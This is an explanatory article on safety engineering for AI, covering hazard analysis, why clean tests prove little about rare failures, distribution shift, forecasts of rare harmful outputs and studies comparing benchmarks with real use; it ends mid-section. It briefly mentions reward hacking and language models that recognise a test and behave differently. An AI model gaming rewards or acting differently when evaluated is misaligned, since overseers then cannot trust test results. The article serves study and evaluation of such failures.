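# Safety engineering for AI systems: from laboratory tests to real-world use

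## What safety engineering is and how it came to be applied to AI

Safety engineering is the practice of identifying how a system could cause harm, designing it to make that harm unlikely or mild, and checking that the design works in use. Aviation, railways, nuclear power and the chemical industry have relied on it for decades, often successfully. Based on the 2022 airline figures in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person who flew every day would be in a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. More recently, engineers have begun to put machine learning components, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions, into cars, medical devices and industrial robots. Companies have also released chatbots and software agents made almost entirely of such components. These systems can behave differently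 in use from how they behaved in tests. How much of safety engineering applies to them depends on the assumptions behind its methods.

### The basic terms

Harm means injury, loss or damage to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm under certain conditions in its surroundings. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This does no harm on an empty pavement but may cause a collision if a child is in the way. Engineers focus on preventing the hazard because they design the robot but can't control the pavement.

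Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown can be compared with a frequent car crash. No system is free of risk. The National Academies therefore call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use. They leave engineers, companies, regulators and the public to debate what that level should be. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military use. Dietterich (2025), a machine learning researcher, gave one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable figure for a lorry on a motorway.

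Reliability, unlike safety, is the probability that a thing performs as specified, over a given time and under given conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as legs of that kind normally do. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean touchdown, so the program shut down the descent engines and the craft fell. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact.

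A tank of flammable gas with thin walls and a relief valve is an example of an unreliable but safe system. It is unreliable because its walls are weak and the valve lets gas out whenever the pressure climbs. It is safe because the valve keeps the pressure too low for a rupture to do much damage. Thicker walls without a valve would make a rupture rarer but more violent, because the gas would be at a higher pressure when the walls gave way.

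Robustness means continuing to perform when conditions differ somewhat from the expected ones. Machine learning researchers call a model *f* robust at an input *x* if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, where *d* measures the distance between inputs and *ε* is a small margin. For example, a classifier that recognises a stop sign in a clean photograph should still recognise it when the picture is slightly blurred or tilted. Researchers made one road-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few small stickers on the sign. The definition does not specify which disturbances *d* should measure, and every classifier has some inputs so close to a boundary between classes that the condition fails for them. A model can also meet the condition by giving the same wrong label to every nearby picture. The *Safety* chapter therefore puts robustness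 under reliability.

Resilience is the ability to cope with or recover from conditions nobody predicted. Dietterich describes resilient systems as "poised to adapt". The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, users, tasks) in which designers intend a system to work, such as motorways by day in good weather. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. It can occur inside the domain as well as outside it, for instance when the training data included few examples from part of the domain or came from a simulator.

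### The functional safety process

Functional safety assessment is the usual procedure for engineering such systems. Its general standard, IEC 61508, covers all kinds of programmable equipment, and cars, railways and aviation have their own standards. The National Academies describe the procedure in eight steps and observe that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system". In practice, that means knowing what the system is for, having a written description of its function, and being able to examine its parts one at a time.

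The first step is hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways the system could reach a hazardous state, including the consequences of each component's failure. The analysts have to know the system and its surroundings well enough to list what could go wrong. This is roughly possible for a warehouse robot, but a car on public roads will meet kinds of vehicles and objects that its designers never listed, even within its design domain. The analysts also cannot look for gaps in a large neural network by reading through it, as they could with a program.

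Risk assessment then assigns each hazard a likelihood and a severity, so that the team can deal with the worst first. The likelihoods are useful only if they stay the same. Training minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become more common. Medical imaging has this problem when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients uses a system trained on a university hospital's patients.

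In the third step, engineers develop a mitigation for each risk they have found. A safeguard helps most when it is separate from what it guards and does not fail at the same time, but this is hard to achieve with learned components. An automated car should not operate outside the conditions it was designed for, but detecting fog may require the same kind of learned vision that fog degrades. Novelty detectors, which should flag unfamiliar inputs, have the same weakness. A network represents only the features its training task required, so an object that is new in some other respect can be mistaken for a familiar one.

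Machine learning disrupts the fourth step, the safety requirements specification, more than any other. For conventional software, an engineer can write that a valve must open above a certain pressure, but nobody knows how to write a rule for recognizing a car in an image. The National Academies explain that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written specification. That set is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. For inputs outside the set, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs call for similar outputs. The examples can also specify the wrong thing. One system that had learned to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, because that rule worked on its training examples. The later steps of design, verification and certification all refer back to the specification, so these problems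 affect them too.

Design and development, the fifth step, divides the overall risk target among the subsystems, on the assumption that each can meet its share. The National Academies put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, at 97.0 per cent, citing work from 2019. They compare this with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for a component in a safety-critical system. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet accuracy is measured on single photographs and a car's cameras see each object many times. A more recent model would also narrow the gap a little. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, so these details do not change the committee's conclusion that existing learning methods cannot close it alone. Designers have to get the safety from elsewhere in the system, for example from radar and lidar, or from a rule that the car slows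 down when the camera's classifier is unsure.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system is the right one for its purpose. Developers may present the results as a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence. Mathematical proofs about neural networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large models, so developers have to rely on testing. Test results predict how a system will behave in use to the extent that the test data resemble the conditions it will meet. The National Academies found that, for novel situations in particular, nobody can confirm this resemblance before the system is in use.

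The seventh step, maintenance and monitoring, traditionally means watching for degradation and restoring the system so that it meets its requirements again. With a learned system in an open environment, engineers must also repeatedly identify novel cases, collect data on them and retrain the system. Each retraining changes the component, so it is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. The final step, certification and documentation, requires a standard to certify against. According to the National Academies, many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

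### Accidents in which nothing fails

Much of this practice developed around a model of accidents as chains of events, most of them component failures. Moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal bursts, and fragments hit a worker. To prevent the accident, engineers break the chain at some link with a coating, thicker metal, a diaphragm that gives way first or a mesh screen. Leveson grants that this works well for simple physical failures. She objects that the analyst chooses where the chain starts and which conditions belong in it, and that this choice has consequences. For example, before a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, incidents with the same type of aircraft had led to a bulletin with a fix for the flight control computers. Because nobody had labelled the computers a "cause" of those incidents, the bulletin recommended the fix but did not require it. The airline decided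 to wait until the computers next needed repair, and the crash killed 264 people.

A chain of failures also cannot explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no component failed. Leveson's alternative, first proposed in the paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed in the book, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers state constraints on the behaviour of the whole system ("the engines stay on until the craft is on the ground") and ask what enforces them. An accident happens when the enforcement is inadequate, whether the trigger is a broken part, an outside disturbance or two sound parts interacting badly. On this account, safety is a property only of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant it will be used in.

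Enforcing a constraint requires a controller, human or automatic, with a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. Leveson traces many accidents to errors in the model. The lander's control software treated the craft as already on the surface. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, assumed that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, no indicator light showed their position, and the crewman who was supposed to close them was asleep in his cabin. Those responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions with the information they had, but did not know how their decisions affected one another.

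Leveson writes that failure is always relative to a requirement, so where nobody has specified or assumed a requirement, there can be no failure. A machine-learning component specified only by examples comes close to this case. If it misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume, it is hard to name the requirement it broke, and an analyst looking for the failed part has little to go on. Engineers can still write a constraint for the whole vehicle, such as keeping a wide margin around anything that the cameras cannot identify and that might move. With component failures, they can also multiply the failure rates along a chain (if the failures are independent) to get a probability of harm and compare it with the tolerable risk, but they cannot do this for a missing constraint, because it does not come with a rate.

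Others have since made the case for AI specifically. Dobbe, who draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, argues that design choices about the model or algorithm cannot make a system safe on their own, and that the analysis must include the context of use and the people affected. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should move the other way. This seems clearly right for a car, where sensors, brakes and rules can compensate for the learned component's failures. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which may have little system around it and has no written definition of the conditions it is designed for. The National Academies note that those conditions are only implicit in the model's data. Their committee did not focus on chatbots and limited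 "safety" to physical harm. The *Safety* chapter also counts stress, financial loss and damage to society as harms, and under that broader definition chatbots and software agents fall within the subject.

### How the phrase and the field arose

American aerospace engineers created system safety in the 1950s for intercontinental missiles, as Leveson recounts in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Standard techniques had missed problems at the interfaces between components until missiles were lost. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as the short form, and presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. Until then, researchers had mostly spoken of "machine ethics"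 or "friendly AI". This is Yampolskiy's own account, and the paper acknowledges that someone may have used the phrase informally before him and cites a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title.

The new name drew more on engineering than the content did. Yampolskiy worried mainly about a machine far more intelligent than people. He thought engineers should not test such a machine as they ordinarily test software, by releasing a nearly finished version to users or just running it to see what it does.

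In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which brought the subject closer to the systems people were building. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and divided the topic into five research problems. One was distribution shift, and another was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They used an imaginary cleaning robot as their running example.

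Publications have grown steadily since that year. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed the nearly 2,800 results to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and they see the whole body of work as a natural extension of older technological safety. Their search method partly explains that result, because they included the term "robust" alongside "safe" and "align" and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of more speculative risks takes place. In engineering terms, work on noise and outliers is also work on reliability. Still, it has become common to see AI safety as related to older safety engineering. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) teaches AI safety as part of safety engineering, next to aircraft and nuclear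 power, and the National Academies want a new engineering discipline that draws on both traditions.

Around 2020, attention began to shift from imagined failures to recorded ones. That year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe revisited the 2016 problems using cases from real deployments. The change was gradual, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had already published a timeline of failures in 2016. It included a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983, a robot that killed a man in 2015 and a fatal accident with a self-driving car in 2016. They saw an exponential trend in the timeline, but it cannot support that reading because they chose the entries by hand and had no count of how many AI systems were in use each year. The growing list of failures could as easily reflect more systems, or more people reporting failures.

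## What theory says a test can and cannot establish

A test gives a failure rate, unlike a list of recorded failures, because the tester knows how many trials were run and how many failed. But when people will use a system millions of times, the failures that matter may be too rare to appear in the test. The tester then has to draw a conclusion from trials with no failures.

### How much a clean test proves

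Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which makes the 95 per cent upper bound about 3/*n*.

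If a company tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no harmful answer, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300 harmful answers a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases well. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, and so gives 100 harmful answers a day, would pass the same test 37 per cent of the time. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the company would need three million conversations without a harmful answer.

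*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

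Even 275 million miles is a lower limit, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. A fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Lesser harms are more common, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. The test that takes 275 million miles for deaths takes 1.6 million for reported crashes. Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven enough miles to allow some of these comparisons, but mostly while carrying passengers.

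### The same problem in flight software

Engineers working on aircraft software had met this difficulty more than two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli wrote that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

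They also considered whether a tester could extend the downward trend in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, instead of waiting. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was good enough. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. Flight controls do not qualify, since they process ten or more inputs a second. Language models come closer, because a developer can run many copies at once and each can answer faster than a person types. Three million test conversations would be expensive but possible. Someone or something must still judge the answers, and the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated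 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10 per cent of its answers. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14 per cent of answers, considerably more often than GPT-OSS. The choice between them would depend on which failure worried the developer more.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how confident someone should be in a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion, they derived the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should give the program an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of surviving a further billion hours would require a billion hours without failure first.

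An observer who wants to claim much more than this needs a source of confidence other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who has 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini examined the possible grounds for such a belief and found each of them weak. A development method with a perfect record over *n* projects has, on the same assumption of initial ignorance, a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again, which is only 6/7 after five successes. Mechanical engineers can build a part to withstand more load than it will ever carry, but software has no such general measure of stress because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

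Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and the only way they saw to rule this out was another long run without failure. Retraining a learned model raises the same problem each time.

Engineers can still build very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches that for years met a limit of three minutes of down-time a year. The operators knew this because they had many switches in service for a long time. Testing usually cannot establish such reliability before the software enters service.

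### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble use. The 3/*n* bound requires test cases drawn independently from the same population as the cases the system will meet. Ten thousand conversations produced by rewording a hundred templates are not independent, since they mostly repeat the same hundred trials. A language model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, in which case identical inputs would not be enough to make the trials resemble use.

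A simple example shows what a change in the inputs can do. Suppose that common cases make up 99 per cent of use and a model fails on 0.1 per cent of them, while rare cases make up 1 per cent and it fails on 10 per cent of those. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%.

If the rare cases rise to 10 per cent of use, perhaps because a new group of customers arrives, the rate becomes

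0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 10% ≈ 1.1%.

The model is unchanged but fails more than five times as often.

The bound has the same problem. With this mix, a test of 10,000 conversations contains about 100 rare cases. If the test finds no failures, the bound for those cases alone is 3 per cent. If they rose to 10 per cent of use, they could produce 3,000 failures in a million conversations, ten times the 300 implied by the overall bound of 3 in 10,000. A developer can avoid this error by testing each group separately, with enough trials in each, and recalculating the total when the mix changes. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends a similar approach to training, in which engineers divide the operational design domain into scenarios and collect data to cover each one, with more effort where the risk is greater. Engineers usually gather whatever data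 are available. The guarantees of learning theory then hold only for inputs from the same distribution as those data, and the error can be arbitrarily large if use concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly.

The National Academies distinguish three causes of distribution shift. Testing each group separately deals properly with only one of them, a change in how common the different cases are, as in the example above.

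Another cause is a gap in the data. A network that learned stop signs from clear photographs will have trouble with signs in snow or darkness. In one robot experiment, success at grasping objects dropped sharply when the scene or the shape of the gripper changed. A test set taken from the same collection as the training set has the same gap. Reweighting cannot fill it because nobody has measured a failure rate for the missing cases.

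Engineers simulate rare and dangerous situations because they cannot collect enough real ones, but the simulated scenes differ from real ones in ways that may affect the model. Many trials without a failure in a simulator give a tight bound on the failure rate in that simulator. To apply that bound to real driving, engineers need separate evidence that the simulator matches real road conditions.

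### New things and the detectors meant to catch them

A test cannot include things that do not exist yet, however well it covers today's conditions. The National Academies call a setting an open world if a system operating in it will meet new kinds of object or event, such as new vehicles or diseases, without leaving its design domain. Things that exist but are rare pose a milder problem, since a test may miss them by chance. A test of 10,000 cases has a 5 per cent chance of containing no examples of a kind of input that makes up 3 in 10,000 cases, and a 90 per cent chance if that kind makes up 1 in 100,000.

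A novelty detector can allow a system to slow down, stop or hand over to a person when an input is unfamiliar. Such a detector typically compares the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of known kinds, so it can miss features that the network did not learn to represent. A network that learned only to tell cars from lorries needs size and outline, and it may not represent what a vehicle is dragging. A lorry trailing a loose cable could then produce the same internal representation as any other lorry, and the detector would not flag it. Developers try to prevent this by training on more varied data, but they cannot know that the data vary in every respect that will matter.

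Dietterich reports that large general-purpose vision models have brought major improvements in detecting anomalies in images, but adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Researchers usually test a detector by holding some kinds of object out of training and counting how many of them it catches. The resulting miss rate applies to new things that resemble the held-out ones, so measuring a detector still relies on the assumption it was supposed to relax, that future inputs will resemble the test data.

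Other detectors check whether a system is still inside its design domain. These detectors can make sensing errors, as in the fog example. They also need a boundary to check, and Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has one only in narrow applications.

### Models that tie on the test set

Sometimes the test set contains no case that would reveal the difference between a good model and a bad one. The network that used snow to tell bears from dogs shows how this can happen. If every bear in the test set stands in snow and no dog does, a model that recognises the animals by their shape and a model that uses only the background both get every picture right. In summer, the second model labels the bears as dogs.

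More pictures of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. The 3/*n* bound would shrink for both, and it would be correct for both as long as the bears were in snow. To tell the models apart, a tester needs pictures on which the two rules disagree, such as a bear on grass. But choosing such pictures requires suspecting the background, and a large network may rely on cues that nobody has thought of.

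D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The one a developer gets may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting point. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models could behave very differently in deployment, and gave examples from vision, medical imaging and language processing.

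Underspecification differs from distribution shift, although the two often occur together. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, and underspecification explains why two models with the same test score can respond to that change so differently. It also weakens the argument that a retrained model is as safe as the old one because it has the same score, since the new model may have reached that score in a different way. The National Academies therefore want testers to look for spurious correlations as well as estimate error rates.

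### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The 3/*n* bound uses only whether each trial failed. Testers can learn more from a language model. It draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt it refused may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Since 2025, researchers have tried to use these chances to forecast failures that did not occur in the test.

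Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call this chance the elicitation probability. They estimate it for every prompt in a small test set and look at the highest values, because a few prompts often account for most of the risk. Each probability *p* becomes a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

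log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts scoring above *ψ*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the point where *S* = 1/*n*. This gives the score that about one prompt in *n* should exceed.

Suppose, for illustration, that one test prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent halves with this tenfold increase in prompts, and if the line continues, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. One prompt in 10,000 should then have at least a 10⁻¹·⁵ chance, or about 3 per cent, and one in 100,000 a chance of about 18 per cent. A developer would learn from 1,000 harmless-looking trials that a larger release was likely to produce the harmful answer.

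To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set, then compared the forecast with the true value. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent over a wider range of set sizes. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72 per cent.

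A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. These errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, rather than the probability that it would give a useful answer of any kind. Forecasts were also good in a smaller experiment with sampled answers, where they correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more often than not.

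The method also requires the test prompts and the deployment prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say so, but did not study what happens when this requirement is not met. They suggest building test sets from past use, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, far smaller than the billions of queries that popular chatbots receive.

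Estimating the probabilities takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 per cent. The size of these increases is less certain than their direction, because an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful and its mistakes add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark most requests as failures even if no answer were harmful.

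Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples a test needs. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for this by giving each harmful answer less weight. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples without a failure would only give an upper bound of 6 in 1,000. The tester needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a close variant.

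Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

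Forecasts that extend a straight line fitted to test scores can be wrong for two reasons. The scores may stop following the line beyond the range of the test, and the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. This may be why the forecasts did better in the earlier experiments, where one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, so they varied less than real users' prompts do.

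Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting formula cannot solve this. If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can predict the second from the first. They therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small set and a large one, and adjust the model until its scores on the small set give a good forecast for the large one. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The pool has to include the rare inputs or sufficiently similar ones, so the method can help with failures too rare for a small test but protects much less against situations that nobody has collected.

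## Controlled experiments that compare test conditions with use

Experimenters know many of the differences between a test and ordinary use in advance. For example, people will phrase questions in their own way, and an agent will do the same job many times. Experimenters can introduce one such difference, keep the rest of the test the same, and measure how much the result changes. They cannot do this for situations that no one has thought of.

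The National Academies distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which measures the quality of a trained model, from application-centric evaluation, which measures how a whole system behaves in the setting where it will be used. They found that machine learning researchers have concentrated on learner-centric evaluation, and mostly on performance under expected conditions. They call application-centric evaluation "largely a green field", with little guidance in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on evaluating a system once it is part of a product.

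Older experiments on distribution shift, too, focused on the model rather than its use. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets published in 2021, included tissue slides from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and models generally did worse on such unfamiliar data. But the experimenters changed only the inputs; they still compared the model's answers with an answer key, and nobody used the model for a practical task. More recent experiments have changed other parts of the test.

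### Adding people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied people using a language model to decide whether they need medical care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient with symptoms at home. They revised each one until they agreed on which of five courses of action was right, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The experimenters randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

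Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of responses and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Tests of the models alone would have given a developer good reason to expect them to help.

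Information was lost at two points, the first between the person and the model. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the person mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

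The second loss was between the model's suggestions and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because each answer was a single option out of five. On that measure, the gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

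Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the same problem. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while people using it scored below 20 per cent. They also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either in all ten conversations or in none. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real people scored only about two or three points higher, and for naming conditions there was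 no relationship between the two groups' scores.

The participants were reading about an invented illness, so they felt none of the urgency or fear of a real one. They also had all the symptoms written out for them, whereas a patient has to notice them first. The experimenters collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones. Bean and colleagues think newer models would do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would. Finding out would require another trial with people, since the experiment shows that neither an exam nor a simulated patient can substitute for one.

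### Changing the standard of acceptance

An automated test also needs a rule for what counts as success, and that rule may be looser than the one applied in use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the patched program passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer would review the patch before merging it into the program.

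For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers and over time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

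After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Some of the rejected patches were merely badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and these matter more for safety because the automated tests missed them.

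METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected every patch that failed the automated tests. OpenAI has pointed out that such tests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so they may fail a different but valid solution. METR looked for this error in 27 problems and found it in one. The sample is too small to rule out a rate of 15 per cent, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

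The agents also had only one try, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores had been rising more slowly than the automated ones, but this result depended on which models it included.

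### Repeating the task

Most benchmark scores are averages over many tasks, with one attempt at each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often rely on a single run and too rarely state how many they used. Two other measures require repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works, while pass^*k* is more relevant for a company whose agent issues refunds without supervision.

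If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

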